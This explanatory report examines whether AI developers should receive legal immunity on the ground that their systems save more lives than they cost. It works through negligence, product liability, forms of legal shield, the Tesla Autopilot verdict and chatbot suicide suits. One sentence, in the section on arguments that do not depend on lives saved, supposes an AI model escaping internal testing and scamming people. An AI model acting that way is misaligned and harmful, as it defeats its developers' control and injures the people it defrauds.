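# Should AI developers be immune from lawsuits if AI saves more lives than it costs?

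## What does liability do, and what forms can a legal shield take?

AI liability is the question of who pays when an artificial intelligence system injures someone. In the United States, this is mostly governed by tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Families have sued the makers of chatbots over suicides, and crash victims have sued the makers of cars that partly drive themselves. Some people object to such suits, arguing that a technology that prevents more deaths than it causes should be shielded from lawsuits over the deaths it causes. This report calls this the net-lives-saved argument. How much a shield would change depends on what an injured person can win today and on which of several different kinds of shield a legislature picks.

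### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. Its most general claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

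In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi hits Joan Pike in a crosswalk at dusk. She has $200,000 in hospital bills and $100,000 in lost earnings, and a jury would value her pain and suffering at $600,000. The company that builds and runs the taxi had learned six months earlier that its software sometimes missed pedestrians in low light. It had a fix ready but put off installing it.

Duty is easy to establish, since anyone who puts a vehicle on the road owes care to pedestrians. The company breached that duty by delaying the repair. For causation, Pike must show that the repaired software would have detected her in time. Showing that the company was careless and that its taxi hit her is not enough. If she proves all this, she can recover $900,000, and possibly punitive damages if the jury finds the company's conduct egregious.

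Other victims of AI have weaker claims than Pike, because negligence law protects people against physical injury far more readily than against purely financial or emotional harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built chatbot that draws a child into sexualized conversation and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence doctrine, the family would probably recover nothing from anyone, so a shield would take little away from them.

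Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two standard examples, a neighbor's pet tiger and a contractor's dynamite, which fall under a rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. If that rule covered driverless taxis, Pike would not need the evidence about the delayed fix.

A version of strict liability also applies to companies that sell defective products. Courts have justified it partly on the ground that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer can. How strict it is in practice depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly soldered sensor on one taxi out of a thousand. The seller pays for harm from such a defect even if its quality control was excellent. A design defect is a flaw in every unit. Courts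 often follow the "Restatements" of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. The Institute treats a design as defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe, as quoted in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. Pike could meet the alternative design requirement by pointing to the fix. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts.

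Some states let a jury ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) found that about half have dropped or restricted that test in favor of weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. A plaintiff who must show that a better design was feasible is proving something close to negligence, whatever the claim is called.

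It is unclear whether any of this product law applies to AI models, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says tort liability applies unless a law explicitly removes it, and no general law removes it for software.

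### Paying the injured, and preventing the next injury

A damages award pays Pike's bills and gives the taxi company a reason to install the next fix on time. The Congressional Research Service adds punishment as a third purpose, and Grey (2025) adds in *Removing Torts* that lawsuits expose substandard conduct. Pike's lawyers, for instance, could demand the company's internal messages about the delay.

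Economists distinguish two factors in preventing harm, care and activity level. Care is what a firm does to make each use of its product safer. Activity level is how much of the product the firm makes and people use. Driving is the usual example, and *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) used it when first developing the distinction. A driver takes care by watching the road and keeping to a safe speed, and the driver's activity level is the number of trips. Even careful drivers sometimes hit people, so more trips mean more injuries.

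Negligence law encourages people to take care but does little to limit how often they do something risky. Suppose a careful drive to the shops costs the driver $2 in time and attention and carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing a pedestrian $300,000 of harm. The expected harm is $3, so the trip's total cost is $5, but the driver values it at only $4. Under negligence he goes, because a careful driver owes nothing for accidents and the trip costs him only $2. Under strict liability he also bears the $3, so he stays home. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the full cost as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and h is the harm. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care bears only x. Shavell suggests that courts do not consider the number of trips because they would struggle to work out the right number.

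The same applies to businesses. In Shavell's 1980 article, taxi firms that drive carefully are not liable for injuries to pedestrians under a negligence rule, so their fares leave out the cost of those injuries and passengers take too many rides. Full immunity would also free firms from paying for injuries caused by careless driving.

The arithmetic above assumes that the driver gets the whole benefit of the trip. If strangers also benefit and the firm collects nothing from them, making it pay for every injury may discourage a worthwhile activity. Ramakrishnan takes this as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for AI developers, but says explicitly that it does not justify cutting negligence liability to a minimum.

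The line between care and activity can also be hard to draw. Weil has argued that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable when its model behaves dangerously in ways nobody could predict or prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. His reading of the cases seems right, although judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether making a product at all was careless.

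### The forms a shield can take

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) describes thirteen federal statutes that limit or displace state tort law for defendants such as food donors, gun makers and suppliers of material for medical implants. Supporters argue that such laws spare firms the cost of litigation and encourage risky but useful work. The laws also leave some injured people without compensation and weaken a deterrent to carelessness. The forms of legal shield below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each is applied to Joan Pike's $900,000 claim. The statutory terms in her example are invented unless a real law is named.

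A **presumption of reasonable care** allows the lawsuit but favors the company. Pike already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption matters only if it is hard to overturn, for example if the statute demands especially clear evidence. She could probably still win the full $900,000 if she had the company's messages about the delayed fix, but would probably get nothing without them. The SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, has a similar presumption. Under specified conditions, courts presume that a defense for government contractors bars the claim, and the plaintiff may try to rebut that presumption.

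Under a **safe harbor**, a firm earns protection by meeting stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the version most often discussed for AI, in which developers gain immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosure. If the taxi company passed its audit and published its safety data, Pike recovers nothing, even though the company delayed installing a known fix. If it skipped the audit, she can sue for the full $900,000. The outcome therefore depends on the conditions, and one requiring firms to install known safety fixes promptly would have preserved her claim. The Future Society warned of "liability-washing", meaning that companies might commission audits to escape lawsuits, in a public comment collected in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

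A **damages cap** lets the plaintiff win but limits the award. With a cap of $250,000 on pain and suffering, Pike would collect that sum plus her $300,000 in bills and lost earnings, for a total of $550,000. Congress limited damages in certain lawsuits over the Y2K computer glitch. A cap on pain and suffering alone hurts people with little or no income most, because pain and suffering makes up more of their claim.

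Another form of shield is a **statute of repose**, which ends liability a fixed number of years after a product is first delivered. Congress enacted one for small aircraft in 1994. An ordinary filing deadline, by contrast, usually runs from the injury or its discovery. With a five-year cut-off, Pike could recover full damages if the taxi entered service four years ago, but nothing if it entered service six years ago, even if she sued the day after her injury. If a product's maker rewrites its software every few weeks, the drafters would have to decide whether an update restarts the period.

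**Preemption** is the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, and it can block lawsuits brought under state law. Congress can displace state law entirely or only in part. Suppose a federal statute forbids states to impose their own design requirements on driverless vehicles, and courts treat a jury's finding of defective design as such a requirement. Pike's design claim would be barred. A claim that the company maintained its fleet carelessly might survive, but the lawyers would spend a year or two arguing over whether a delayed software fix is design or maintenance. Whether Pike receives $900,000 or nothing would depend on the wording of one clause in the statute.

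**Full immunity** bars the lawsuit even where ordinary law would make the defendant pay. Pike gets nothing from the company and is left with whatever her own insurance covers, if she has any. Congress has barred certain suits against gun makers over other people's misuse of firearms, and Section 230 gives internet platforms immunity for much of what their users post. Many immunity statutes contain an exception for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and Pike's lawyers would argue that the delay falls within it. Grey reports that thirty states enacted COVID-19 shields for businesses in 2020 and 2021 without giving infected people any other way to obtain redress. Grey thinks the shields were probably unnecessary, because few plaintiffs could have proved where they caught the virus, and argues that legislatures should start from a presumption against immunity.

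Lastly, a legislature can pair **immunity with a no-fault fund**, which pays the injured without proof that anyone was at fault. Childhood vaccines have one such program, and the PREP Act, which protects makers and providers of medical products in a public health emergency, has another. The PREP Act fund pays limited amounts for medical expenses, lost income and death, and nothing for pain and suffering. On those terms Pike could receive up to $300,000, a third of her claim in court, without proving that the company delayed anything. A pedestrian hit by a taxi that was not at fault, who would lose a negligence suit, could also collect. Although this arrangement bars lawsuits as completely as full immunity does, many victims would be better off with it than with several of the milder shields.

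Congress tried another form of shield in the swine flu program of 1976. People injured by the vaccine had to seek compensation from the United States instead of the manufacturer, but the government could then sue the responsible manufacturer in specified circumstances to recover the money. A similar arrangement could compensate Pike and still give the company a reason to install the fix.

### What a shield leaves in place

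Immunity from damages does not by itself stop regulators or prosecutors. Unless the statute provides otherwise, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could still investigate Pike's taxi and order a recall, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. Haykel notes that crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles have led to civil and criminal proceedings. These actions would not pay Pike's hospital bills, but they would keep some pressure on the company.

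That pressure is weaker for developers of general AI models. Ramakrishnan finds no rules for AI development comparable to the testing, disclosure and recall rules for cars, chemicals and consumer products. But federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, have said their existing powers apply to automated systems, and the commission has forced companies to destroy algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents.

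## How does the net-lives-saved argument run, and who makes it?

Supporters of the net-lives-saved argument rarely set it out in full. It has four premises:

1. The technology prevents more deaths than it causes.
2. The threat of lawsuits delays the technology, shrinks its use or makes it worse.
3. A legal shield would remove that effect without an offsetting loss of care.
4. No cheaper remedy would do as well.

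The conclusion is that the law should shield the technology's makers from lawsuits over the deaths it causes. "Cheaper" here means less costly to injured people.

### Why the conclusion needs all four premises

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 100, for a net saving of 900 lives. Its owners promise to expand it by a fifth if the legislature shields them from lawsuits. If they stay just as careful, the larger fleet will prevent 1,200 deaths and cause 120. The net saving rises to 1,080, so the shield saves another 180 lives a year.

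If the first premise is false, the argument fails, because expanding a fleet that kills more people than it saves causes more deaths. If the second premise is false, the owners would have expanded the fleet anyway, so immunity saves nobody and 120 families lose the right to sue.

The third premise fails if the owners respond to the shield by putting off repairs. If the larger fleet then caused 360 deaths instead of 120 while still preventing 1,200, the net saving would be 840 lives, 60 fewer than before the shield. The fourth premise fails if a limit on punitive damages would have persuaded the owners to expand just as much. Full immunity would then save no more lives than the limit, and the families would lose their compensation.

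So a product can save many more people than it kills and still save fewer if its developer has immunity than if it doesn't. The first premise also concerns the technology's effect so far, while immunity affects how much more people will use it. Driverless taxis that save lives on dry city streets may not do so on icy mountain roads, where a company with immunity might send them next.

### Self-driving cars

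Tesla chief executive Elon Musk gave a short version of the argument on April 6, 2026, in an X post that EVBase reproduced. Commenting on a video of a Tesla avoiding a pedestrian on a highway, he wrote that even if the company prevented 90% of the million annual car accident deaths, "Tesla will still get sued for the 10% who did die." According to TeslaMagz, he added that most of the people saved would never know it, and ended, "Nonetheless, it is the right thing to do."

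Musk did not ask for immunity. He asserted the first premise, though Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* finds no support for it in Tesla's published safety data. His complaint about lawsuits hints at the second premise, but his last line counts against it, since he evidently plans to continue anyway.

The remark about people who never know that a Tesla saved them helps the argument more. Car buyers will pay extra to protect themselves, but a pedestrian whom the car avoids pays Tesla nothing. The pedestrian's safety is an uncaptured benefit, meaning a benefit to other people that the firm isn't paid for. If Tesla must also pay for the pedestrians its cars kill, it may build too few cars.

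In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that people overstate the danger that liability will discourage innovation. If AI is as promising as its supporters believe, he says, developers will have strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for the harm it does. He compares them to steel and electricity producers, who should pay for their pollution even though their products are useful. The comparison works well where customers pay for most of a product's value to society, as steel buyers do, but less well for pedestrian safety, which nobody buys. Benefits that developers aren't paid for don't by themselves justify immunity, and Ramakrishnan treats them only as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability.

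### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

Musk's 10% could include both people who would have died in ordinary cars too and people who would be alive if the system did not exist. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 people who still die each year belong to the first group and 20,000 to the second. The technology then prevents 920,000 deaths a year and causes 20,000, and only those 20,000 count against it in a tally of lives saved and lost.

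Electrek accuses Musk of treating every crash as one that Tesla merely failed to prevent, when the families suing Tesla generally say its system did something wrong. They allege, for example, that it steered into a barrier, braked for no reason or failed to recognize a stationary object. They also say Tesla's marketing led drivers to rely on the system too much. Tesla answers, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), that its cars are safe if drivers stay attentive and that the technology saves lives when used correctly.

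In a design-defect case, courts usually compare a Tesla with a safer Tesla rather than with an ordinary car, so the company may owe damages for a death that its system failed to prevent if a better version would have prevented it.

The largest verdict so far over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, came from a crash that fits neither group neatly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the crash in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning and did not brake. It hit the SUV, which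 struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The judge had let the jury consider punitive damages because she thought it could reasonably find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life (Fortune, 2025). Tesla has appealed.

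There is good evidence on both sides about whether Autopilot caused this death. The plaintiffs' own expert conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But McGee said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Federal regulators later concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against McGee for inattention in three months without significantly restricting his use of the system. If he looked away because he trusted Autopilot, the system helped cause a death that might not have happened with an ordinary car.

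Business groups see the case as a failure to prevent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, says that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included three features:

- software to keep Autopilot off in areas like the one where McGee crashed
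- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The Chamber objects that the plaintiffs demanded these features only because the car already had Autopilot, so Tesla might have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. The Chamber predicts that other manufacturers will learn from this and abandon features that would have "saved countless lives."

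This second premise is a reasonable worry if juries punish companies for safety features that help but do not go far enough. The worry is weaker if Autopilot made McGee less attentive, because a car that encourages its driver to look away needs a driver monitor more than an ordinary car does. The Chamber's argument about innovation is also a prediction, and the Chamber names no feature that a carmaker has withdrawn. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) more bluntly calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

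The Chamber wants the appeals court to reverse the verdict, which is a much smaller request than immunity. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the same, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they ask it to eliminate the punitive damages or limit them to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million without reducing the victims' compensation. If what manufacturers fear is very large punitive awards, limiting them may be enough, and the fourth premise would fail.

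### Chatbots

Critics of liability for chatbots say it makes the product worse. In April 2026, Jess Miers and Ray Yeh argued in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that liability could leave suicidal users with less help. Miers teaches law at the University of Akron, where Yeh is a law student. They point out that over a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help.

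Miers and Yeh expect a company that faces liability for any conversation later linked to a suicide to protect itself by having its chatbot recite the 988 crisis line's number whenever a user seems upset, or end the conversation. Some users, they predict, will feel ashamed and stop talking about their distress. They also expect the company to invest less in detecting suicide risk, because every attempt to help could expose it to a lawsuit. They suggest that lawmakers consider liability shields like the one Section 230 gives internet platforms.

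If Miers and Yeh are right, a shield would make companies more careful, and the third premise would be easy to satisfy. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with social media companies, which restrict discussion of suicide under regulatory pressure. They do not show how many people such restrictions have harmed. Some of the behavior they criticize comes from statutes and would continue even with a shield against damages. California requires chatbot providers that discuss mental health to have a protocol for suicidal users, such as directing them to a crisis line. Miers and Yeh also mention a Pennsylvania lawmaker's proposal to fund AI models that identify suicide risk among veterans, which would not deprive injured families of damages. They present it as a companion to a shield, but it might achieve part of the same result without one.

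Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports a liability shield for companies that try to help distressed users, and considers it compatible with a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. It also argues that nobody can reliably identify which chatbot conversation caused a suicide. But it is equally hard to identify which conversation prevented one, so this uncertainty weakens the first premise as well as the plaintiffs' claims.

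Omary and Huddleston (2026) make a similar case in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue against the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require users to verify their age and bar anyone under eighteen from "companion" chatbots. They concede that nobody knows how many lives generative AI has saved through better access to mental health support. But they think there may be dozens of unseen good outcomes for every suicide or case of "AI psychosis," and they cite a study in which 30 users of the chatbot Replika credited it with saving them from suicide.

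Omary and Huddleston would combine a shield like Section 230 with a safe harbor for companies that invest in better detection of mental health problems. This is better designed than a bare shield because it would give companies a reason to keep investing in care. Omary and Huddleston's evidence for the second premise is indirect, because the penalties they discuss are the bill's fines of $100,000 per violation. A company that feared those fines might react differently to negligence suits, which a careful company can win.

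The difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one matters here too. Miers and Yeh object to the idea that chatbot companies must prevent suicide. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at fourteen after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot, is suing Character.AI and Google on different grounds. According to Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, she claims that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards contributed to the decline in his mental health. A legislature could protect a company whose chatbot tried and failed to help a suicidal user while still allowing claims like Garcia's. Such a law would be hard to draft, since a chatbot might both try to help a user and contribute to the harm in the same conversation, but it would fit Miers and Yeh's reasoning better than a shield that covered every suicide.

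### Arguments that do not depend on lives saved

Others want to limit AI developers' liability for reasons that have little to do with counting deaths. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, observed in February 2025 that innovative technologies have very often had limited exposure to tort suits. His examples include COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. Vaccines are the example most obviously tied to saving lives, but Ball's main concern is innovation.

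His examples do not show that the shields caused the innovation. Congress may protect industries that already look promising, and cars have improved enormously while their makers remained open to lawsuits. Ball himself doubts that AI should keep software's usual freedom from liability. One compromise he considers is a safe harbor for developers who follow industry best practices.

In another Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argues that companies providing a foundational technology should not be liable when users misuse it, but should remain liable for their own misconduct. He says that if xAI were testing a model internally and it escaped and began scamming people, xAI should pay. His argument concerns who is responsible for a harm, so it would apply equally to a technology that saved no lives. It would not exempt Tesla from liability if its own software steered a car into a barrier.

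Frazier objects to a patchwork of state laws. When he wrote in June 2025, legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. He argued that judges and state officials may lack the expertise to set clear rules, that small developers would struggle to comply with dozens of different laws, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI. Others often frame this last point as competition with China. Frazier wanted Congress to override substantive state regulation of AI.

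A patchwork of state laws is a reason for uniform rules, but those rules need not shield developers. Congress could also end the patchwork by making every AI developer strictly liable. Weil adds that the basic elements of negligence already vary little from state to state. The argument from international competition supports a shield more directly, but it would also justify shielding any product that helps American companies stay ahead, including one that kills more people than it saves.

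A Florida bill would have created this kind of indiscriminate shield for driving systems. State senator Leek (2026), in *An act relating to liability of advanced driving system manufacturers and developers*, gave its purposes as innovation, safe deployment and reasonable certainty about liability. The bill would have barred most claims over a system's design or performance unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence of one of four things, such as fraud or a violation of a federal safety standard. The manufacturer would not have had to show that its system saved any lives. One exception covered systems operating outside the conditions their makers intended, but it excluded driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, so a future plaintiff in Angulo's position could not have relied on it. The bill died in committee in March 2026, although Electrek notes that Leek can file it again next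 session.

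## Does liability law already give credit for lives saved?

Courts already give some credit for lives saved, mostly when they decide whether a defendant was careless or a design was defective. They can count benefits to people other than the plaintiff in that decision, but they generally ignore those benefits when setting damages. They also rarely ask whether a product as a whole does more good than harm, which is the central comparison in the net-lives-saved argument.

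### The Hand formula

The best-known rule for weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it could prevent comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B < PL. Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so it could not recover all of its losses from the companies that ran the tugs.

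Few precautions remove a danger completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm, as Weil explains in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Suppose a driverless taxi company can spend $2 million on software that would cut the chance of killing a pedestrian next year from 50% to 20%. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, the software prevents $3 million of expected harm, and the company is negligent if it does not install it. Now suppose the software would also make the taxis brake for shadows, adding a 20% chance of a fatal rear-end collision. The net reduction in expected harm falls to $1 million, which is less than the software costs, so the company may reasonably leave it out. Judges and juries seldom have figures this precise, but they can reason the same way without them.

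A defendant can avoid liability entirely when the precaution that injured the plaintiff protected other people's lives. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) cites a 1940 New Hampshire case in which a telephone company injured a customer with a loud noise on the line. The noise was a side effect of precautions that protected bystanders from electrocution, and the court found the company not negligent.

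The court in that case weighed a single precaution, not whether telephones were good for New Hampshire. Weil makes this point about AI in his reply to Frazier, where he calls the usual negligence analysis "a fairly narrow inquiry." If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety practices, not whether building the system was reasonable in the first place.

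Weil presents this as a weakness of negligence law because it lets companies off too easily. But it also limits the defenses companies can raise. An ambulance driver who hits someone while texting cannot defend herself by citing the patients she delivered safely that year. A taxi company also cannot excuse a skipped repair by citing the lives its fleet has saved, since the fleet would have saved them with the repair too.

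Keeping the inquiry narrow is practical because a jury hearing about one crash is badly placed to compare whole industries. Weil quotes Richard Posner, a judge and a leading economic analyst of law, on a railroad that could prevent accidents only with brakes costing more than the accidents. Taken literally, the Hand formula would also require a court to consider whether the freight should have gone by canal, but Posner did not expect courts to make such comparisons. One exception is the drug case that Ramakrishnan cites, in which a company could be careless simply by selling a drug.

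### Comparing a product with a safer version of itself

Courts ask a similarly narrow question in most design-defect cases. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, usually by comparing it with a feasible alternative. Benefits to other people can count too. For example, a plaintiff might argue that driverless taxis should never exceed 15 miles an hour. If that limit would save four pedestrians a year but cause thirty other deaths by sending riders back to their own cars, a jury could reasonably reject it.

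A plaintiff generally cannot win by arguing that a product should not exist. Lawyers call this theory "category liability," and Schwartz and Silverman (2016) say courts wisely reject it because it would drive lawful products off the market. Twerski and Henderson also present the alternative design requirement as a protection against such claims. Developers therefore already have some protection from juries that dislike chatbots or driverless cars in general. They would have less in states where courts still ask whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, because that test leaves little room to consider benefits to anyone else. Clune notes that critics consider the test vague and easy for juries to misuse.

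Ordinary tort law comes closest to the net-lives-saved argument in comment k, a passage about "unavoidably unsafe" products in the Restatement (Second) of Torts of 1965. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes caused serious injuries but was justified to sell because untreated rabies is almost always fatal. Under comment k, the seller of such a product is not strictly liable for the harm it causes if the seller prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Courts have applied the rule mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. California's courts apply it to every prescription drug, while most other courts decide product by product.

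Comment k is much narrower than immunity. The seller remains liable for negligence, and the rule covers only dangers that nobody knows how to remove without losing the product's benefits. The rule would not have helped the taxi company that injured Joan Pike, because the company had a fix ready. The developer of a language model would have a better argument for protection if the harm came from factual errors that no known training method eliminates. The developer would still have to warn users about those errors and persuade a court to extend the rule beyond medicine.

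### Do juries see the people who were saved?

Juries that are allowed to weigh benefits may still do it badly. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. The label warned against using it in arteries like his, and his doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight. Riegel needed life support and an emergency bypass, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, and a federal statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements to devices approved that way. The Court held that the statute preempts most lawsuits over the safety of those devices.

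Justice Antonin Scalia based the decision on the statute's wording, but he also explained why Congress might trust juries less than regulators. A regulator would ask how many more lives a riskier but more effective device would save. A jury sees only the harm, Scalia wrote, because "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court." Similarly, the pedestrians a driverless taxi avoids hitting might not be represented in a lawsuit over one of its crashes.

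Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but did not join this part of the opinion. He found no evidence that Congress had weighed the injured against patients who would suffer without new devices, and said the Court was making its own policy argument. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, pointed out that a manufacturer could show the jury the FDA's approval as evidence of due care. Most states let juries consider such evidence, although it does not settle the case. In presenting it, the manufacturer's lawyers would also speak for the patients who are not in court. Ginsburg added that new drugs go through a review at least as rigorous as the one for devices, yet people injured by drugs had sued for decades.

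Justice Anthony Kennedy's comments at the oral argument are also hard to reconcile with Scalia's account. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Riegel v. Medtronic may leave no remedy for patients*, Kennedy was concerned that a jury would essentially repeat the FDA's weighing of risks and benefits. If so, juries do consider benefits, and Scalia cited no evidence on how accurately they weigh them. Scalia's worry that juries undervalue benefits is plausible, since an injured man in the courtroom is more vivid than a statistic, but it might justify better expert testimony rather than an end to lawsuits.

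A year later, the justices divided over the same point in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Stevens (2009) wrote the majority opinion upholding damages for Diana Levine, who lost an arm after being injected with a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The drug statute has no clause like the one for devices. Justice Samuel Alito objected that juries see only the "tragic accident," as reported in California Healthline's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Drug Company Liability Argument*. Breyer (2009) noted that lawsuits sometimes help the FDA discover unknown hazards. Lawsuits can therefore save lives too, and the people they save are also absent from the courtroom, like the patients Scalia described.

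Even if Scalia was right about juries, his reasoning does little to help AI developers today, because it depends on an expert agency having already weighed the benefits. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. It once approved a heart device for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternatives were so poor. After approval, manufacturers could not make changes affecting safety without permission. Most devices never went through this process. In 2005 the FDA fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through an easier route, which mainly requires a device to be equivalent to an older one. The Court had already decided that this route does not give manufacturers the same protection from lawsuits.

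No federal agency approves chatbots or general AI models in this way. To get Medtronic's protection on the same grounds, a developer would have to submit each model for approval, and probably each significant update. Since 2008, manufacturers of fully approved devices have rarely had to compensate injured patients, according to Fox Business' *Supreme Court sets high bar for medical device lawsuits*, though patients can still sue over violations of FDA rules.

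### Should damages be lower when the defendant also reduced a risk?

Some scholars also want courts to count benefits when setting damages. In *Offsetting Risks*, Porat (2007) imagines a doctor choosing between two equally useful treatments. Treatment A carries a 10% chance of a $5,000 injury to the patient's left arm, an expected harm of $500. Treatment B carries a 10% chance of a $4,000 injury to the right arm, an expected harm of $400. If the doctor carelessly chooses A and the injury happens, a court would award $5,000. Choosing A therefore exposes the doctor to $500 of expected liability, although it makes the patient only $100 worse off on average.

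Porat would reduce the award from $5,000 to $1,000, since $100 is a fifth of $500. He argues that full damages lead doctors to practice defensive medicine, which patients pay for. He would leave the injured patient's remaining $4,000 loss to private or social insurance.

Although Porat's rule resembles giving credit for lives saved, it would not help most companies that skip a safety fix, because it compares what the defendant did with what it should have done. The taxi company in Joan Pike's case should have installed its software fix on time, and the delay made nobody safer. So she would still receive her full $900,000, however many lives the fleet had saved compared with human drivers. If the delay had added $5 million of expected harm to pedestrians but spared passengers $4 million of expected harm by reducing hard braking, Porat's rule would cut her award to a fifth, or $180,000.

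Porat accepts that current law fits corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer should repair the wrong done to the victim. Coleman goes further in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, a reply to a later article by Porat, and argues that tort law has its own way of matching liability to wrongdoing and that Porat's examples reveal no problem with it. On this view, Pike's award should depend on what the company did to her, regardless of any good done to others.

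Porat and Eric Posner apply the same economic reasoning to benefits for third parties. Suppose a driver rushing a heart attack patient to the hospital hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian loses 100 and the patient gains 80, so society loses 20. Today a negligent driver owes the pedestrian the full 100. Courts would treat a drug company in much the same way if its drug unexpectedly hurt some customers and helped others. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a court made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock even though the owner had acted reasonably to save the ship.

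Porat and Posner describe two ways to make the driver bear only the net loss of 20. The driver could pay the pedestrian 20, leaving the pedestrian to seek the other 80 from the patient, or pay the pedestrian the full 100 and recover 80 from the patient. They would allow credit only for benefits that the wrongful act made more likely. If an ambulance would have brought the patient in just as quickly, the driver should get no credit. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company should get no credit for comforting a user who would otherwise have called a friend or a crisis line and been just as safe.

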